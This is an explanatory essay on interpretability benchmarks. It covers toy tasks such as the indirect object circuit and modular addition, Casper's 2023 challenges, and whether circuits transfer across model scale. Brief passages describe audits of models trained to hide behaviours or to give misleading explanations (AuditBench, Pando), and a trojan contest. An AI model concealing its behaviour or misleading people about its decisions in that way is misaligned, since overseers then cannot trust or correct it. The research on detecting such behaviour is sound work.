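# Why interpretability benchmarks should move beyond toy tasks, and what realistic test suites for mechanistic explanations require

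## What is an interpretability benchmark, and what makes a task a toy?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs are good, but nobody can simply read the learned method off those numbers. Many researchers want to recover that method for safety reasons. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, they hope to detect and control dangerous behaviour that tests of a model's answers could miss. An interpretability benchmark is a standard, fixed set of models, tasks and scores for comparing the tools they use.

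Many of the field's best-known successes involve small networks or simple tasks. Critics call such tests toys, a word that covers several different complaints. Knowing what an explanation in this field looks like helps to separate those complaints.

### A running example: the indirect object circuit

GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 with 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how the model does it. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The correct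 name's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token that twelve layers update in turn. Each layer has twelve attention heads (144 in total), which move information from one token's position to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which transforms the information at each position separately. A component is any such part whose output a researcher can measure or replace.

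Wang and colleagues claim that the model follows a three-step rule: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Duplicate Token Heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where they reduce the Name Mover Heads' attention to "John". The Name Mover Heads then copy the name they still attend to, "Mary", into the prediction. These three classes and four supporting ones contain 26 heads in total. They form a circuit, which is a subset of a network's components and connections proposed as the part that carries out a behaviour.

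A mechanistic explanation therefore makes two claims, one about which parts matter and one about what each part computes. The standard test of which parts matter is activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input and measures how the output changes. Wang and colleagues used a refined version, running the model on a sentence about Mary and John but giving one head's output the value it would have had in a sentence with three unrelated names. If the gap between "Mary" and "John" shrank, that head was carrying information the task needs. To test the circuit as a whole, they replaced the output of every attention head outside it with an average over three-name sentences. The remaining circuit kept 87% of the original gap, a measure of its faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the full model's behavior. To test what each part computes, they examined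 the heads one at a time. When they simulated a Name Mover Head attending to a name, that name was among the top five predictions in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues report limitations in their account. When they disabled all the Name Mover Heads at once, the gap fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model behave differently, and found differences of up to 87% of the original gap. The circuit includes only attention heads. The MLP layers stayed on throughout and were not explained, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are disabled.

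Components may also be the wrong unit. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers instead look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that each correspond to one concept and change the model's behaviour when altered. For example, the S-Inhibition Heads pass on the position where "John" first occurred, and the pattern of activity that encodes this position would count as a feature. Researchers can look for such patterns with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

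The 87% measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, not whether these 26 heads are the true mechanism. For GPT-2 small, nobody has the ground truth, which is a correct answer known independently of the explanation under test. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that without ground truth, nobody can confirm that a check accepts true circuits and rejects false ones. Some researchers get around this by building networks that carry out an algorithm chosen in advance.

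### What a benchmark adds to a case study

Wang and colleagues chose their own task, wrote their own templates, decided what to substitute for a disabled head, and set the criteria for judging the result. That is normal for a case study, but another team with another method will choose differently, and the two sets of numbers will not be comparable. Even GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task has at least three published values. Wang and colleagues report 99.3%, which measures how often the model ranks the right name above the other name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same model, reports 79.7% on its own prompts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, required the model to generate the answer and got 92%.

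If the task varies this much, scores for explanations of it will vary too. Scores are even harder to compare across different kinds of tools. Barez and colleagues note that researchers judge sparse autoencoders by how accurately and sparsely they reconstruct internal activity, and circuits by how much of a behaviour they recover, even where both tools could serve the same purpose.

A benchmark fixes these choices for all contestants. MIB, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixes four tasks, a set of models, the scoring formulas and, for every test sentence, the second sentence that supplies the patched values. The second sentence partly determines what is being tested. If it swaps in a random name, the circuit only has to account for why the model prefers "Mary" to that name, not why it prefers "Mary" to "John". Contestants develop their methods on public data and then upload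 their results for scoring on a private set, whose indirect object sentences use names and objects that are not in the public sets. Because the methods were tested under the same conditions, Mueller and colleagues could report, for example, that features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons at isolating the variables a model uses, a comparison that no single case study could have supported.

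In Mueller and colleagues' view, a benchmark is also a claim about what researchers in a field should consider important. A leaderboard of easy tests will reward methods that do well on easy tests, so it matters a great deal what counts as easy.

### Five ways to be a toy

A second famous case is easy in different ways. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained only on addition modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 gives 13. The network has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised those first. Much later in training, it began to get the unseen sums right as well, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

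A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network does something else: it converts addition into rotation. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents the input a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), a point on a circle, and does the same for b. Its middle layers then apply the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. For each candidate answer c, the final step computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum exactly when c is correct. A single wave would leave near-ties, because some wrong answers land at almost the same angle. The network therefore adds up waves at five frequencies, and these all peak together only at the right answer. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five from the output, the network's error rose sharply. When they deleted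 everything except the five, its error fell by 70%.

Both cases are toys, though not in the same respects. A test can be easier than real use in five ways:

- The model is small.
- The task is simple, so that a person could write out a full solution in a few lines.
- The training is artificial: researchers made the network for the experiment, by teaching it a single task or by building a known algorithm into it.
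- The researchers selected the problem because it looked solvable.
- The contestant already knows the answer.

| | Indirect object circuit | Modular addition network |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | Yes by current standards: 117 million parameters | Extremely: one layer, roughly 230,000 parameters |
| Simple task | Yes: a three-step rule, 15 templates | Yes: one operation, 12,769 possible inputs |
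| Artificial training | No: the model learned from general text | Yes: it learned this task and no other |
| Selected as solvable | Yes | In part: it shows grokking, in a stripped-down network |
| Answer already known | Partly in 2022, fully now | Not in 2023, fully now |

The row on training shows why the title of the indirect object paper can fairly include the words "in the wild". GPT-2 small learned to pick indirect objects while learning to predict text in general, without being trained specifically for that task. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over from other heads, and heads that push against the correct answer. We should expect similar complications in larger models. The modular addition network, by contrast, solves its task with a single circuit.

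The order reverses when the tasks are compared by how much researchers knew about the answer beforehand. Wang and colleagues say they chose their task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm", which means they had a good hypothesis before they examined the model. They still had to find the heads, but they knew roughly what to look for. Modular addition was the more open question, even though its network was smaller and more artificial. The obvious hypothesis would have been wrong, and the periodic patterns inside the network came as a surprise. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) recounts a later finding by Zhong and colleagues that even on this one task, transformers use one of two algorithms, the "Clock" or the less familiar "Pizza".

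That advantage ended once the solution was published, because later researchers and the AI systems they use as assistants could already know it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description of the indirect object circuit that GPT-5 gave from memory. A test can therefore become a toy even if the test itself doesn't change. Publication also makes a task more attractive to study. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, which used indirect objects again in 2026, lists among its reasons a one-token answer that is easy to score, templates that vary in controlled ways, and an existing literature to compare against. These reasons are sensible for a single study, but when a whole field follows them, its evidence is concentrated on the few problems that were convenient to begin with.

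The five respects are not fully independent, because a model has to be able to do a task before anyone can explain how it does it. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 small got 3% of grade-school science questions right and none of the addition problems, so a realistic task requires a larger model. But a fairly realistic model can still be tested on a toy task. For example, MIB also runs the indirect object task on Llama-3.1 8B, which is nearly seventy times the size of GPT-2 small.

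### What toy tasks are good for

The plainest argument for toy tasks is that they need little computing power. Gupta and colleagues trained their test networks on a single graphics card, usually in one to eight hours each. Barez and colleagues cite thousands of processor-hours for fitting one kind of feature-finding tool to a model with nine billion parameters. Needing less computing power also lets more people take part. Nanda and a co-author, Tom Lieberum, did the modular addition work as independent researchers, and the team published a notebook that anyone can use to reproduce it.

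Toy tasks also allow checks that are impossible in realistic settings. With only 12,769 possible inputs, Nanda and colleagues could test their network on every sum it had not seen in training, whereas nobody can list every sentence a language model might receive. A toy task can also isolate one difficulty at a time. The indirect object templates vary the names but keep the grammar fixed, so when patching a head changes the output, the change has to do with names. Wang and colleagues compare this kind of work to biologists' use of a few well-studied species. The comparison has some merit, because their discovery of backup heads offers a lesson that applies at any scale: a part may be important even if the model survives its removal.

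However, a task that isolates one difficulty leaves out the others. Recovering the only circuit in a single-purpose network is no evidence that a method could find that circuit among thousands of others. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a great deal of manual effort, that their measures apply to small networks on one task, and that larger models solve harder problems with larger and more numerous circuits. Barez and colleagues still count toy models with known mechanisms among the promising directions for shared benchmarks, alongside suites that cover factual recall, reasoning and capabilities relevant to safety.

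## What did the 2023 challenges on two small networks show?

Researchers chose their own problems when they studied the indirect object circuit and the modular addition network. In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, chose two problems for contestants to solve. He wrote two secret programs, used each one to label a set of inputs, trained a small network on each labeled set, and published the networks. For each network, contestants had to recover the program and explain, with evidence, how the network did its task. They could use any tool, and Casper would judge the explanations. He writes in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that he wanted to see the field tackle a problem "not specifically selected to be solvable" by its methods.

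Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn together solved one challenge in early May and the other, with a reservation, later that month. Each challenge took them about 24 working hours, plus a few days of further tests. Several other people got stuck, and Casper had expected both problems to remain unsolved for longer. At the winners' request, he and Neel Nanda donated the $1,500 prize money to AI Safety Support.

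### The image challenge

MNIST is a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Casper's program labeled each image by its distance from one reference image, a handwritten 1, regardless of the digit shown. It calculated this distance by adding up the differences in brightness at each pixel. Images at a small or large distance got the label 1, and images at a medium distance got 0. A small convolutional network (a design that scans an image with small filters) learned to label 95.58% of the test images correctly.

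Heimersheim and Hobbhahn focused on the 200 neurons in the layer just before the output. They reduced each image's 200 values to two and plotted the results, which formed a V. Images the network labelled 0 sat at the corner, and those it labelled 1 lay along the two arms. To find out what the arms represented, they generated the image that most strongly activated each neuron. Most looked like either a 1 or the photographic negative of a 1. When they ran the reference image through the network, it landed at the far end of one arm, and its negative fell along the other.

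By their account, 48 neurons detect images similar to the reference, 31 "anti-detectors" respond to images similar to its negative, and the other 121 do nothing useful. The network outputs 1 if either group fires strongly enough and 0 otherwise.

Their version of the labelling rule looks different from Casper's. They multiplied each pixel's brightness p by (r − 0.5), where r is the brightness of the same pixel in the reference image, and added up the results to get a similarity score. Images in a middle band of scores got 0. But if every reference pixel is either black (r = 0) or white (r = 1), then

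|p − r| = r − 2p(r − 0.5)

so the total distance is a constant minus twice the similarity score. The two rules are therefore almost the same, differing only because the reference image has some grey pixels. The solvers' rule matched the network's own labels on 96.2% of images, and Casper confirmed that they had found his function.

They also tested the mechanism, because a rule can match the network's labels without describing what its neurons do. They first set a group of neurons to zero, but this made the network label almost everything 1, because the anti-detectors' resting contribution is below zero. Setting each neuron to its lowest observed value worked better. Without the anti-detectors, the network did no better than chance on images resembling the negative, but about as well as before on images resembling the reference. Removing the detectors had the opposite effect.

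Their most demanding test was causal scrubbing. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation as a claim about which internal values are interchangeable. If a neuron does nothing, for example, replacing its value on one image with its value on any other should not change the output. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn gave the supposedly useless neurons values from random images. They gave each inactive detector a value from another image on which it should be inactive, and each active detector a value from an image with a similar score. With all these swaps made at once, 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same, so the explanation fails on the rest.

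Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic's researchers had less success with MNIST. They report in the Transformer Circuits Thread that a digit classifier's neurons appear inscrutable once it has a hidden layer, and that they gave up on the problem and moved to language models. Casper's labels probably made his network easier to interpret, because a network can produce them by comparing every image with a single picture, whereas recognising ten digits takes more than that.

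The hint, a reference image that Casper published with the challenge, also helped. He later regretted publishing it because one person used it to find the labelling function by playing with the model, without any mechanistic work. Casper is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded anyway. They had already seen 1s and negatives of 1s in their generated pictures, which supports his view. But their final rule uses the exact image in the hint, so nobody knows how close they would have come without it.

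### The number-pair challenge

The other network takes two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112. Casper's program keeps a running total, starting at 0:

1. If x² is less than 200√y, add 3.
2. If y² is less than 600√x, subtract 2.
3. Raise x to the power 1.5 and drop the fraction. Take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5, and add the result to the total.
4. If x + y is less than 133 and the total is below −3, add 5.5.
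5. If the total is negative, the label is 0. Otherwise it is 1.

Here is the program applied to two pairs:

| Step | x = 10, y = 50 | x = 20, y = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 is less than 1,414: total 3 | 400 is less than 632: total 3 |
| 2 | 2,500 is not less than 1,897: total 3 | 100 is less than 2,683: total 1 |
| 3 | 31.6 becomes 31, remainder 7, add 2: total 5 | 89.4 becomes 89, remainder 1, add −4: total −3 |
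| 4 | 5 is not below −3: total 5 | −3 is not below −3: total −3 |
| Label | 1 | 0 |

The second pair only just gets the label 0. If its total had been −4, step 4 would have raised it to 1.5 and the label would have been 1.

On a grid with one row for each x, step 3 produces irregularly spaced horizontal bars, because it depends on x alone. Steps 1 and 2 produce curved boundaries, and step 4 produces a straight one. Casper trained a one-layer transformer on half of the 12,769 pairs, and it labelled about 97% of the other half correctly. Its mistakes were all near the curved boundaries. As a hint, he published two pictures of the whole grid, one with the correct labels and one with the network's. Contestants could therefore see the network's label for every pair, but not the program.

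Heimersheim, whose username is StefanHex, posted the team's answer on 25 May in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (2023). They found that the network made little use of attention. When they froze each attention head's pattern at its average, the network still gave the same label for 92.9% of pairs. With attention frozen, the network's internal state just before the MLP layer is a sum of one set of values for x and another for y, and only two directions in that state had much influence on the label. In effect, the network looks up two numbers for x, a(x) and c(x), and two for y, b(y) and d(y). It outputs 1 when both of these hold:

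a(x) + b(y) > s and c(x) + d(y) > t

where s and t are fixed thresholds. The MLP layer supplies the "and". These four tables, with one entry per possible number, reproduce 91.5% of the full network's labels. In a causal scrubbing test of the claim that only the two threshold comparisons matter, about 94% of the labels survived.

### Why nobody recovered the program

The solvers argued that Casper's program could not be read from this network because the network had never learned it. They found no squares, square roots or remainders in the weights. The tables held whatever numbers fitted the training pairs, which is a compressed form of memorisation. The network labelled most unseen pairs correctly by interpolating, or treating them like nearby training pairs.

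Even if the network had been perfectly accurate, contestants could at best have found one of many programs that give the same labels. For example, the total is always a whole number before step 4, so adding 5.2 there instead of 5.5 would leave every label unchanged.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not consider this a failure, since they had wanted to know what the network does and had mostly found out. Casper had asked for the program, and one of his main reasons for setting the challenge was to show how hard recovering it is. But he thought the solution was too thorough and illuminating to reject, so he declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". The solution also did not explain why the network handled the irregular bars so well and made its mistakes at the curves, which Casper wanted to know.

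Both challenges used the labelling program as the right answer, but finding that program was a poor measure of understanding the network. In the image challenge, someone found the program by playing with the model and learned nothing about its mechanism, while Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained most of the mechanism in the number-pair challenge without finding the program. A benchmark that scored only the program would have passed the first solver and failed Heimersheim and Hobbhahn. A network may not have learned the program that produced its training labels, so a designer who knows that program still has to establish which one the network learned.

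*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) discusses networks trained on a known algorithm's intermediate states as well as its final answers. Even these networks may learn a shortcut that gives the right answer without following the algorithm's steps.

### Do networks learn programs or interpolate?

Casper drew a much wider conclusion from the number-pair network. He thinks cherry-picked successes have encouraged a false belief that neural networks fundamentally learn programs. If networks mostly interpolate, he argues, researchers should not expect to find anything like the rotation algorithm in ordinary models, and attempts to explain such models thoroughly will make very limited progress. He also became less hopeful about "microscope AI", the proposal to learn about the world by studying what a model has learned, because even a complete account of the number-pair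 network would not reveal the rule behind its data.

A belief close to the one Casper attacks does guide the field. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says mechanistic interpretability rests on the belief that networks have a mechanistic description that humans can understand, and adds that researchers do not yet share a formal definition of such a description. Commenting as scasper around the time of the challenges, Casper gave a fairly strict definition, writing that mechanistic interpretability means program synthesis. This may be why he made a program the target.

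The modular addition network is a counterexample to any claim that networks only interpolate. It is closely comparable to Casper's network, because Casper adapted Nanda's code and both networks are one-layer transformers that take two numbers from 0 to 112. Nanda and colleagues trained theirs on a smaller share of the pairs, and it got nearly all the others right. It could not have done so by copying neighbouring answers, because raising either number by one always changes the answer. In Casper's task, long runs of neighbouring pairs in a row share a label, so interpolation works well except near the boundaries, where the network made its mistakes. This difference between the tasks may be enough to explain why one network found an algorithm and the other apparently didn't.

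The amount of training could also matter. Nanda and colleagues found that, before the delayed jump in accuracy, their network gradually built the rotation mechanism alongside the sums it had memorised. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorised part last. Accuracy on unseen sums approached 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data, and the jump did not happen without any such penalty. Someone who examined the network early in training would have found memorisation and might have drawn Casper's conclusion.

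A few months after the contest, another researcher re-examined the number-pair network and argued that it does contain a coherent algorithm. Every row of correct labels follows one of six patterns: all 0s, all 1s, or a sequence that switches once or twice, starting with either label. On this account, x determines the row's pattern, and y determines where a pair falls relative to the switching points. Four deliberately chosen neurons, out of the MLP's 1,024, are enough to match the network's label on 98.7% of pairs. One pushes whole rows towards 1, and the others push the left or right part of a row towards 0 or 1.

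Attention also did more than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had thought. Leaving one of the eight heads unfrozen raised the match with the full network from 92.9% to 97.1%. The re-analysis also partly answers Casper's question about the curves. A simple classifier could recover x, which gives the row, from the network's state after attention every time, but it could recover y, the position within the row, only 78% of the time. This imprecision about y would produce errors mainly where a row switches from one label to the other.

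Casper thought this account went slightly further than the original solution and offered to donate another $500. The new account's author pointed out that if it is right and the original is wrong, then a wrong explanation passed causal scrubbing. Both may be partly right, since in both the network looks up values for x and y, adds them and applies thresholds.

A lookup table and a program are hard to tell apart here. Step 1 of Casper's program asks whether x² is less than 200√y. If table a held −x² for each x and table b held 200√y for each y, checking whether a(x) + b(y) is greater than 0 would perform that step. Steps 2 and 4 can be done the same way. Whether the network "learned the program" therefore depends on how closely its tables follow the formulas. The later researcher found that, for one neuron, the values for x and y add up to a roughly constant total along the line x + y = 133,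 the boundary in step 4. But the tables were more jagged than the researcher had hoped, and the evidence for the curved boundaries was weaker. Longer training might have smoothed the tables, but the researcher had not tried it.

Some networks combine both kinds of solution. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network that computes solutions by looking ahead. It shows that this computation affects the network's output, but that competing rules of thumb can still override it when the network chooses a move. Even when a network has clearly learned an algorithm, the task may not determine which one. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), which introduced the two modular addition algorithms mentioned earlier, reports that networks switch sharply from one to the other as their width and attention strength change. Networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm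 in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. If so, the number of different algorithms depends on how abstractly the researcher describes them.

Casper's conclusion is too broad for this evidence. He described one of his two networks as having a "coherent, easily-explainable solution", and the other is still disputed. But his warning to benchmark designers holds, because they cannot assume from the task alone that a network contains a neat program to find.

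### "Completely toy"

Casper described both challenges as "completely toy" and wrote that future challenges and benchmarks should not be. Both networks were tiny, and each had learned one invented task. The challenges improved on earlier case studies mainly because the contestants had not chosen the problem and did not know the answer in advance. His next contest used an image classifier with hidden flaws called trojans, and its results are in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*.

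A commenter on the retrospective objected that Casper had gone from one extreme to the other. The commenter argued that toy problems are accessible to more people, can isolate one difficulty, and make it easy to test immature ideas, which rarely perform well enough at first to justify a lot of work. Researchers could use a standard set of toy problems to decide which ideas to develop further, then discard those that fail on larger models. Casper replied that toy problems, cherry-picking and a lack of scalability had helped make the field relatively unproductive.

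Casper's reply doesn't really answer the argument about screening. When he launched the challenges, he said that an approach that fails on problems like these is probably not very promising for safety work. He and the commenter therefore agree that failure on a toy problem is informative, but they disagree about how much success is worth and whether researchers actually go on to discard the methods that don't scale. The commenter's plan depends on researchers discarding those methods, and Casper's complaint is that the field has too often stopped before doing so.

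Toy contests have continued, sometimes with clearer scoring. Alejandro Acelas set three challenges on small transformers in which a computer scores each submission against a held-out test set, so no judge has to decide whether a solution fully counts. In 2026, Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* still offered about one small network a month to reverse-engineer.

Tiny networks can also be very hard to explain if the standard is high enough. In January 2026, ARC, an alignment research group, released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC counts an explanation as good if it can be used to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as running the network on random examples would with the same computing power. ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand a network with 32 parameters, but they have failed with a 432-parameter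 network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out roughly what some of its neurons compute and built a more accurate network by hand, but they could not turn this into a good enough estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn checked their explanations by running the networks on examples, so their two solutions, as they stand, would not meet ARC's standard.

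## Do results on small models carry over to large ones?

Casper and his critic disagreed about how much success on a toy problem is worth. Where the toy is a small model, the case for discounting success has four premises:

1. Safety researchers want methods that work on the large models that companies deploy.
2. Large models are harder to explain. They have more parts, each run costs more, and they may spread one behaviour over more of those parts.
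3. A method that copes with a large model should therefore cope with a small one.
4. Many methods that cope with small models would not cope with large ones, because they depend on testing every part or having a person inspect each one.

Passing a test on a small model can be much weaker evidence than failing it, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate methods would work on large models. All 10 pass the small-model test, and so do 45 of the other 90. Of the 55 methods that pass, only 10 would work on large models, so passing raises a method's chance of working from 10% to about 18%, while failing lowers it to zero.

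Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) rely on this asymmetry in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2 2B, a two-billion-parameter model, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, each using at most four of ten listed facts. When the models gave no explanation or a misleading one, the best interpretability tools improved predictions of their decisions by only 3 to 5 percentage points. They argue that methods that struggle in such a favourable setting are unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing a real model. This follows only if the setting is easier in every way that matters. A rule added by brief extra training may leave different traces in a model from behaviour learned in the ordinary way, so a tool suited to ordinary behaviour could fail on the added rules.

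### When a small network lacks the mechanism

The asymmetry breaks down if a small model lacks the structure that a method is designed to detect. Suppose that only 6 of the 10 good methods in the example above pass. The test is then almost useless whether a method passes or fails, because a method that passes has a 12% chance of working on large models and one that fails has an 8% chance, both close to the original 10%.

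*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested three of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When the models had to answer with a letter, the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions got 25% and 26% right, about what guessing would get, while the 70-billion-parameter version got 68%. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better when scored on the text of the answer instead of its letter, so it contained some of the relevant knowledge but could not match an answer to its label. A method for finding the mechanism that picks the correct letter would have failed on this model because it had no such mechanism.

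The ability to answer multiple-choice questions depends on more than model size. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models lacked it because such questions were rare in their training data, not because the task is inherently hard. Later results support this explanation. Mueller and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5 0.5B, which is 140 times smaller than the largest Chinchilla, correctly answered all of their simple multiple-choice questions about object colours.

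A small network may also do the same task in a simpler way. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes networks trained from scratch only on a symbolic version of the indirect object task. A single attention layer was enough, whereas Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads across many layers.

The LessWrong essay *the pea the mouse and the llm* accepts that some mechanisms in frontier systems may never appear in small networks. It still defends studying small networks, because researchers can sometimes trace them exhaustively. But that does not make them a fair test of methods meant for models that nobody can trace that fully.

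### Do larger models reuse the same circuits?

If large models do a task the same way small ones do, an explanation found in a small model might carry over to a large one, even when the method behind it would take too much compute to repeat there. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same data at sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They worked out the indirect object circuit in the 160-million-parameter model, then checked whether the same explanation fitted models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and earlier stages of their training.

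For each step of the circuit, they disabled the heads that should supply the information, then disabled every head that could have supplied it, and compared the damage. If the S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Mover Heads, disabling them alone should do much of the damage. The scores were generally above 50%, and the heads that write the answer scored above 70%. The scores could have been low if the larger models had used a different method, so these results are evidence for transfer.

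The specific heads involved were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, but the model could still do the task. Some heads also played different roles in different model families. Copy suppression heads, which make the model less likely to repeat earlier words, make the correct name less likely in GPT-2 small but more likely in Pythia. A description of the algorithm therefore carried over better than a list of components would have.

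The evidence comes from models much smaller than today's large ones. Tigges and colleagues left the 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit analysis because it would have taken too much compute. They also chose four tasks that small models can do, and they warn that harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, may show a different pattern.

It is less clear whether circuits grow with the model. Tigges and colleagues found that circuit size correlates with model size, at 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. But *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports no such growth for induction, the skill of continuing a repeated sequence (predicting "B" after "A B … A"). It attributes this skill to between 3 and 11 heads in models from 124 million parameters to the billion-parameter class. In Pythia 1B, it identifies 3 of the 128 heads.

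Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, got very different numbers for nearly the same models. He had to disable 22 heads in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B to remove 80% of their ability to continue repeated sequences. Much of this disagreement probably comes from different definitions. Few heads can pass a screening test even when many backup heads must be disabled before the behaviour disappears.

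Venkatesh concludes that attention design is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a circuit is, so some large models may be easier to explain than small ones. He compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, whose attention heads share some components in groups, as he says the heads in most deployed frontier models do in some form. In three Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, disabling one head did at least 80% of the possible damage on the indirect object task, while Pythia models required disabling two to five.

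There are reasons to doubt this. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for the indirect object task and the most important head for recalling facts were both in the first layer. A first-layer head may do something that all later processing needs, so disabling it could break the model without revealing how it does either task. Venkatesh disabled a random middle-layer head as a control, but that does not rule this out. He also acknowledges that the two families differ in training data and methods, so he cannot isolate the effect of attention design. He found no measurable induction circuit in Pythia-160M, although Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in that model's indirect object circuit.

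*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), which compares models of about a billion parameters, warns that a head can show the attention pattern associated with a role even if the task does not depend on that head. Finding heads with the same patterns in a larger model therefore does not by itself show that a circuit has carried over.

### Attempts on larger models

Lieberum and colleagues' study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla was an early test of whether standard techniques still worked on a model far larger than GPT-2. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. Its final scores for the answer letters are approximately the sum of contributions from all its components, so the researchers could measure each component's direct contribution without running the model once for each. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) made up 80% of the positive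 contributions. When the researchers copied these components' values from one question to another, the model mostly gave the answers that fit the question the values came from.

Lieberum and colleagues had less success finding out what the components computed. The most interesting heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. The researchers suspected that these heads select "the Nth item in a list", and they compressed the relevant signals to three dimensions without hurting performance. If the heads used only position in the list, relabelling the options with random letters should have made no difference, but the compressed signals then recovered only a third to a half of the performance. The heads seem to use position together with something specific to A, B, C and D.

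The results on Chinchilla were therefore mixed. The techniques for finding parts scaled up, but the explanations of what those parts did were incomplete. The test was also favourable in some ways, because the researchers used six subjects on which the model did especially well and did not study how it worked out the right answer in the first place.

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict a larger model's circuits from a smaller one's. They scored the importance of each of 528 components in a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, then trained a conversion table to turn those scores into scores for the 700 components of a 3-billion-parameter model. They tested the table on a task they had not used to train it, and rated each predicted circuit by how much of the larger model's behaviour it preserved, averaged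 over circuits of different sizes. Across six tasks, the predictions averaged 0.44, compared with 0.25 for random choices and 0.38 for analysing the larger model directly.

Beating direct analysis on addition is not a strong result, because direct analysis scored only 0.26 there, hardly better than chance. The conversion table also has to be trained on the larger model, so the smaller model is not enough on its own. The predictions got worse when the size gap was larger, and much worse for Qwen-2.5.

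Researchers can now use several kinds of tool on models as large as Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, but a tool that runs at that size is evidently not always useful. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours and asked an AI investigator to identify the behaviours. Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but made almost no difference on another. Sparse autoencoders offered little help on any of the models.

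### What size does to the cost

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component tested. Testing components one at a time can miss backup heads, so a thorough search would at least test every pair. The table shows how much compute that would take, assuming that the compute per run is proportional to the number of parameters. It counts 124 million parameters for GPT-2 small, a common alternative to 117 million.

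| | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1 8B | Chinchilla 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 144 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| MLP layers | 12 | 32 | 80 |
| Pairs of components | 12,090 | 557,040 | 13,517,400 |
| Cost of one run | 1 | about 65 | about 565 |
| Cost of testing every pair | 1 | about 3,000 | about 630,000 |
| Time, if a GPT-2 small run takes one second | 3.4 hours | 14 months | 240 years |

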